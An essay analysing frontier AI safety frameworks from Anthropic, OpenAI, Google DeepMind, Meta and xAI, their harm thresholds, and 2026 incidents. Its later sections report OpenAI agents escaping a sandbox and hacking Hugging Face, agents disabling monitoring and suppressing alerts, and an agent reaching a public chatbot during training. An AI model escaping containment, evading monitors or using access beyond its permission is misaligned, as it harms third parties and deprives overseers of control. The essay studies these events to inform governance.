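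Anthropic would still delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances but doesn't promise to.

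*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception for competitors grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and it would then argue to the US government for regulation. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards by default and adds the stronger ones if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

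Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyber operations, which it had previously been assessing without a formal threshold. The policy did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, the higher bar in the new footnote may have changed which dangers the company watches for.

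### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He had helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, but had come to think that their early, specific commitments were a mistake.

Karnofsky's first reason is that competitors won't pause. If Anthropic paused while competitors continued with weaker safeguards, they would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The old policy would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers when its models reached the next thresholds, which its leaders thought could easily happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights that quickly without a pause that might last years.

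Karnofsky also argues that the commitment distorted the company's judgement. Declaring a threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic to stop, at enormous cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. People there therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model lacked the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards were good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

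This complicates the argument that early limits protect against motivated reasoning. A company can still interpret the evidence in its own favor when it decides whether a model exceeds a strict limit, and it has more reason to do so when the penalty is harsher. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% to 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company has little reason to deny that the model crossed it if the only consequence is publishing a longer report, but it will look hard for reasons to believe the lower figure if the consequence is a year without new products.

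Two ways to get a more honest report are to remove the penalty and to let somebody else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, as the FAA does when it reviews an aircraft manufacturer's analysis. Karnofsky's argument supports both equally, but Anthropic has mostly chosen the first. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report. An outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable reader would need. Anthropic says that no established organisations exist for such reviews, and that it hopes to make them routine.

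Karnofsky's third point draws on Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 protections. The company activated them in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that its new model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had once imagined that a model would cross a clear line, and that the company could then raise the alarm and persuade governments to act. He now expects a long period in which nobody can prove either safety or danger, and thinks a company that stopped during that period would appear to be raising a false alarm.

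Clear thresholds still had an advantage in that situation. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold creates such a moment even when the underlying risk changes smoothly. Without one, a company whose evidence is always ambiguous can reasonably decide every month not to stop yet.

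### A promise that others relied on

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had let people understand the old one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their arguments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026. He thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its commitments, but he thought that it had broken promises people had relied on and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

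Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave the most specific testimony. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Some said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thinks people who break a promise should be accountable for having made it, especially when the promise helped them justify working at the company.

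He points to a written exchange as evidence. Someone had criticised the policy for not making clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment to pause, and said the critic evidently hadn't read the document. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz thinks a plain reading of Hubinger's original comment favours Habryka.

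Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't follow. His main goals were for the policies to push companies to improve their safeguards and to give governments something to turn into law. A voluntary pause was never one of them. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important decisions because of it. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself had been consistent about how weak the commitment was.

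There is strong evidence that Anthropic gave a misleading impression of how firm its commitments were. In 2023, it wrote in bold type that it committed to pause, and the exception for competitors covered only an extreme emergency. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, told critics that the early text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. It is harder to establish how much anybody lost by relying on the promise, because most of the evidence is people's memories of conversations.

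Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, but Anthropic believed it would then lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer. They already thought a pause was unlikely, so they believe less was lost than others do.

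They nevertheless expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifying the release anyway won't attract the same scrutiny as breaking a promise to pause. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. It could easily have promised more, such as a board vote before each release above a certain level of capability. And if the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, they say, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

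The change also reversed part of the original definition of risk. In 2023, Anthropic ruled out justifying its own models by pointing to other companies' dangerous ones. It can now justify a release partly by comparing the release's risk with the risk that other AI systems pose anyway. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

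### Defining the next level before it is needed

Version 1.0 described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels almost blank. Anthropic thought that definitions of levels far beyond current models "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It therefore promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. This was a sensible compromise, because it let Anthropic wait until it knew more but still write each definition before the danger arrived.

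Kasirzadeh was doubtful because the biosafety levels stop at four, and the highest ones cover germs that already exist. If ASL-4 and ASL-5 are undefined, the standard can change as the models improve, and a company can postpone the hardest safeguards until a later level. Hubinger had used Anthropic's promise to answer this kind of doubt, since it meant that conditions for halting after ASL-3 would exist by the time Anthropic reached that level.

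Anthropic withdrew the promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025. It explained that dangerous abilities don't all advance together, so a model might be far advanced in AI research and still weak in biology. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards. In May, less than two months after dropping the deadline, it activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, which is when the deadline would have mattered.

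Anthropic partly described the next level in the same version. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it separated the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job from the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. But it gave no tests for these abilities, and Williams and Freund say the ASL-4 safeguards were never clearly defined. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has asked for a strong argument that a model is safe at each future threshold. It no longer lists the controls in advance because it found such lists too rigid.

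Anthropic's experience partly supports this caution about early tests. Its 2023 threshold for a model that could copy itself turned out to be too low. In 2024 it decided that models with that ability wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards, and that reaching the threshold would instead lead to further investigation. Anthropic had also promised a full round of tests every three months, but found that this forced its staff to test often instead of thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months.

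These were mistakes about tests and schedules, which a company can only improve by using them. They don't explain why Anthropic also dropped the figures for deaths and damage from its definition. Thousands of deaths are as bad in 2026 as they were in 2023, so nothing the company has learned about its models since then could have made those figures out of date.

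## OpenAI's definition of severe harm and the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI still publishes figures much like the ones Anthropic dropped. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company first published the framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

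OpenAI's definition counts grave injuries, which Anthropic's 2023 examples did not, so a chemical attack that killed 40 people and blinded 5,000 would qualify as severe harm. OpenAI says it deals with smaller harms in its other safety work, and that it set a high threshold here so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

A danger has to meet four other criteria before OpenAI fully tracks it. There must be a plausible path from the AI to the harm, and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be new, meaning that the same people couldn't have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion in 2025 because the risks didn't fit the criteria, and now handles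 them through other policies. The last criterion seems to exclude harms that build up slowly and could still be remedied, such as propaganda that wears down trust in elections.

### High and Critical

OpenAI bases most of its decisions on two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

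| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal |
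| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must secure a High model against theft during development and reduce the risk of severe harm before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

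The self-improvement threshold is easier to dispute than the cyber threshold because it has a number, which can be compared with Anthropic's. If AI tripled the speed of research, that would be more than the doubling Anthropic looks for but less than OpenAI's factor of five, though the comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that High "sounds pretty vague" for cyber, and that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. It also says the Critical threshold sounds extremely high.

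According to the same post, it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would want from its safeguards against misuse. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision and can do so without waiting for the group. The company's board can reverse that decision. OpenAI therefore has a number for how bad a severe harm is, but leaves a few people to judge how likely it can acceptably be.

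### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold.

For models at this level, the framework has a guideline to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues something its developer didn't intend, and might deceive the developer or get around the developer's controls. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment, and that the company had broken California's AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" but that the Midas Project had misinterpreted it. OpenAI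 said a model needs the safeguards only if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

Both sides can find support in the text. The framework has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes models that could bypass its technical controls. The safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI can argue that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, so the condition on the risk also applies to the safeguard. The Midas Project can answer that a reader looking up the safeguards would expect any exception to be there.

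An appendix seems to support the Midas Project's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show it has dealt with misalignment. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, which would be a useless claim if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

The two readings differ over what happens when nobody is sure how autonomous a model is. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI has to present evidence, such as tests showing that the model can't act alone, before a large internal deployment. On OpenAI's reading, it can omit the safeguards unless it concludes that the model has long-range autonomy, and the framework has no High or Critical threshold for that ability. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described a model that could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Such tasks fall well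 short of an undirected cyberattack, but they are a good reason to ask for the test results.

OpenAI could have settled the dispute by adding one sentence to the framework, saying either that every model with High cyber ability needs the safeguards or that only those above a stated score on a stated autonomy test do. It could also have said whether a model treated as High only as a precaution must meet all the requirements for a confirmed High model. Instead, OpenAI tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report released with the model, when the release would already have breached the framework under one of the two readings.

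### An attack that killed nobody

The disputed clause describes how OpenAI might lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk if an autonomous model got around the company's monitoring or its sandboxes, the isolated environments where the company runs its models. Five months after the dispute, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, got out of a sandbox.

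Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

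The attack was not close to severe harm under the framework's definition. It killed nobody, so it could only qualify through its cost, and a break-in that cost $1 billion would have to happen 200 times to reach even $200 billion. If OpenAI measured failure only by this definition, it would have had nothing to correct.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks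 on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the attack and to early evidence about a new model, Astra, so the attack alone may not have been enough to cause all of it.

The new rules define one kind of failure as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, regardless of deaths or financial losses. If automated monitors find such a violation, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

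Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is similarly limited to "large-scale internal deployment", so it might not cover agents taking a test in a research environment, even on the Midas Project's reading.

### Whether the agents were already at Critical

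Some critics cited the framework's other definitions against OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) in July that the model "looks awfully like" it met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and what safeguards it would have before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were at Critical on a plain reading of the framework.

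A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI says the agents discovered an unknown flaw, but one successful attack can't show that they could do this to many systems. The second is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. The critics have a better case here, because the agents planned and completed an attack with no human directing it. Whether that attack qualifies depends on whether its methods were novel and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, and the framework defines neither word.

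OpenAI answered indirectly, writing on 7 August that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, and that Astra had taken no part in the attack. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. By that account, no model involved in the attack had reached Critical. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how OpenAI judged novelty, but because the criteria were public, Calvin and Johnson could still ask a precise question within days of the announcement.

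### Near misses below the threshold

A definition written around mass harm gives no information until the harm occurs, which for the worst outcomes is too late. Nuclear regulators dealt with the same difficulty by limiting core damage as well as deaths. An AI developer could similarly keep its figure for severe harm and add a short list of events that count as failures however little damage they do. The events of 2026 suggest several candidates:

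- an agent leaves the environment meant to contain it
- an agent enters somebody else's computer system without permission
- an agent disables or evades monitoring
- the developer learns what its own agents did from somebody outside the company

The third has already happened, according to the Associated Press report on the lawsuit. Early in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

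Incidents such as agent escapes are useful to track because they are frequent enough to count. As an invented example, if a company's agents escaped 50 times a year and one escape in 1,000 led to severe harm, the chance of severe harm would be about 5% a year. If only one escape in a million did, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000. Nobody knows what fraction of real escapes would lead to severe harm, so a count of escapes doesn't measure the risk. But developers can at least observe the number of escapes, which is part of the estimate, and a rising count is a reason to act whatever the fraction is.

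One company's disclosure can also help others find their own failures. After OpenAI reported the July attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A good reason not to call every such event a catastrophe is that a severity threshold low enough to include both a harmless escape and a pandemic would not help anyone decide where to concentrate. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by defining several classes of failure, each with its own limit, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines only one level of harm. If OpenAI defined several levels too, it could put the July attack in a middle one without equating it with thousands of deaths.

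Companies with better monitoring will find more near misses. If each one brings a penalty or a bad headline, the developers that monitor least will look safest. This is an argument for requiring investigation and disclosure after a near miss, and reserving penalties for hiding one. It also supports counting events that outsiders discover, as Hugging Face did.

The number of incidents also depends on the definition. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and the company published six reports covering the previous six months. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the company may have reported only a selection and "losing control" may include events that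 it would classify differently. But without an agreed definition of an incident, it is hard to know which figure better reflects how often something goes wrong.

### The state's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November 2026, although the hack hadn't caused thousands of deaths. He sued under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping, and that it didn't follow its own internal policies. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman said that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that the company had worked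 transparently to understand it.

A court may reject these allegations, but they show that lawyers can quote a company's vague promises of safety against it, not only its published definitions. Much of the state's case concerns general assurances, such as that OpenAI tested its models under strict control and with constant oversight, which Bonta calls misleading. A company that has never said what "strict control" means may find it harder to show that it kept its word.

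### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's strong results in preliminary tests. It then applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model before it had finished testing. This is sensible when a developer suspects a dangerous ability but can't yet confirm it.

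On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description is looser than the official one, which requires "critical systems" and no human intervention. It was probably a plain-language summary, not a new definition, but wording the threshold in two different ways could lead to another argument like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

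The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation. It said in its August post that this work already met its new security requirements, and that a significant number of other tasks remained paused until they did too. If those requirements were the Critical standard, continuing that work was consistent with the framework. A critic could reply that OpenAI was still working on its safeguards, so it had not yet specified a complete standard and should have halted all development. The framework doesn't settle this, because it has no test for when a standard is complete and doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard before work resumes.

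Reaching Critical did not prevent a release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broadly available version with restrictions on its cyber abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse or unauthorised behaviour, and could slow, pause or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Its willingness to risk disrupting ordinary customers' work is some evidence that it took the designation seriously.

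### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the document to cover safeguards across training and deployment. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December, three months after OpenAI designated Astra. OpenAI has changed its practices through a series of posts, but the definition of severe harm and the thresholds are still those of April 2025.

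OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes account of frontier safety laws, defines systemic risk to include foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from developing, storing, using and deploying models. The definition therefore covers models that haven't been released, but it doesn't by itself make an escape that causes little damage a severe harm.

The most substantial part of the new approach so far concerns training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation would ideally amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI did not propose making that a requirement. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or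 nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put the proposal into practice.

It does address one criticism of AI safety cases, that they concentrate on the decision to release a model and neglect how the developer built it. OpenAI had a recent reason to care about how its models are built. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that in September an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

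A safety case for training still needs to state what must not happen, and the existing definition of severe harm is a poor choice for this. If the main claim were that a run won't kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the July test would have satisfied it. A claim that no agent will reach the internet without permission would have failed in July and again in September. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

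Outside assessors have begun to examine claims of this more specific kind. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose work is supposed to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
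2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, even if it did no damage. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

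### The standards for GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites this as an example of delaying a model when the company needs more time "to meet our safety standards".

Those standards seem to be only partly public. Anyone can read the Preparedness Framework, and the November post describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI also says it now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But the phrase "our safety standards" doesn't identify which requirement GPT-6.1 Astra had not met, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for alignment. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but a company could still publish the kind of behaviour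 it tested for and the failure rate it would tolerate.

OpenAI gave up a product launch out of caution, which is more than many critics expected of any company. But if it later releases the model without having published a standard, people outside the company won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI relaxed its requirements.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom. Each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of ability. For the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models.

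They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Using a number avoids arguments over words such as "hardened" and "novel". But perplexity doesn't measure harm, so someone would still have to decide which outcomes to prevent and why a particular score makes them likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

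## What other developers published after the Seoul summit

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023 on their own initiative. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks of their own by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. These promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are voluntary.

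AGORA reproduces the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. If it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government's press release.

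Of the seven parts of a usable definition, the commitments cover the test and the consequence best. They include a note that people should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But they don't specify how bad a "severe" risk is, and a company may base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of use. A company could therefore comply by listing dangerous abilities without stating how likely a catastrophe it would accept. It could also change its approach later if it explained the change publicly.

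### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the original 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and NVIDIA.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither among the twelve companies with published frontier safety policies.

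The most recent outside rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. It used evidence up to June 2026 and found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework, more than a year after the deadline. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. That count is slightly generous because it includes xAI, whose numerical limits apply to a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

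*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The study calculates that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. This partly answers the objection that aviation has had decades to develop its practices and AI companies have had only a few years. The scores measure companies' written promises, and a company with a poor document might behave better than one with a good document.

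### The claim about nine of 12 companies

In September 2026, a picture caption in The Business Times article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claimed that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The caption gives no source and probably combines two separate findings.

The figure of nine matches METR's count of frameworks with capability thresholds. The goalpost wording seems to come from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers used the phrase "moving goalpost" in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the phrase as "moving the goalposts". But the reviewers were criticising only four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta).

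If those are the sources, the caption is also wrong about what the companies moved. The reviewers complained that the four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause when a model approached a danger threshold. A company can make a threshold much less useful without moving it, by removing the consequence. "Leading" is doubtful too, because METR's twelve are just the signatories that published. They include Naver and Magic but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

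### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compared

The table below compares the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, using the versions METR quoted in December 2025. Companies were updating their frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines approached, so some details may have changed.

| Part of the definition | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms counted | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, accelerated AI research, loss of human control | Cyberattacks, large-scale fraud, chemical and biological weapons | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
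| Severity | Harm "at severe scale" | A "catastrophic outcome", illustrated by scenarios | The numerical limits don't refer to deaths or damage |
| Link to the system | For weapons, the model adds to the harm expected without generative AI | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario | The model answers a restricted question, or lies under pressure |
| Likelihood tolerated | No figure | No figure | No figure for harm, but limits on how often the model may answer or lie |
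| Context of use | For weapons, attackers with low to medium resources | Attackers ranging from small unskilled groups to well-funded experts | Any deployed system |
| Test | Evaluations with an early-warning threshold | Whether the model would enable the scenarios | A set of biology and chemistry questions, and an honesty benchmark |
| If the system fails | More safeguards, with conditions for halting release or development | Meta stops development if the risk is critical and it can't reduce it | The system doesn't meet xAI's criteria for deployment |

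Google DeepMind and Meta both describe severity in words that outsiders can interpret very differently. Google's weapons threshold, for example, covers a model that gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold is expressed as a calculation, but Google gives no number to compare the result with. Its threshold for accelerated AI research is similarly loose, requiring progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, whereas Anthropic specifies a doubling and OpenAI a factor of five.

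Google uses a stricter baseline, a world without generative AI, so it can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same help.

Meta's threshold could allow that excuse, depending on what "uniquely" means. One of its scenarios is an AI system that automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run. If Meta includes rival models in its comparison, it could build a system as capable as Mythos and conclude that the system doesn't uniquely enable this scenario.

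However, Meta's scenarios are the most specific descriptions of failure in the three frameworks. A security expert could say that a month is too long, or show that a model has found such a flaw. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this approach "outcome-based" because the developer starts with an attack and tests how much a model would help someone carry it out. It says most companies prefer capability thresholds, which are easier to measure than risk.

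Google's treatment of uncertainty is also worth copying. Google gives an illustrative threshold for misaligned models, which is met when it "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. A model therefore meets the threshold if Google is merely uncertain about the danger, whereas most of the other definitions require someone to establish that the danger exists.

There is some evidence that Google's early-warning thresholds affect what it does. When one of its models reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, the company tested more often and introduced safeguards sooner, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). In its 2026 index, the institute still found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a release without executives' agreement.

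### xAI's numerical limits

xAI has done something that critics of vague safety claims often ask for. It has published two numbers, and a model that exceeds either of them has failed.

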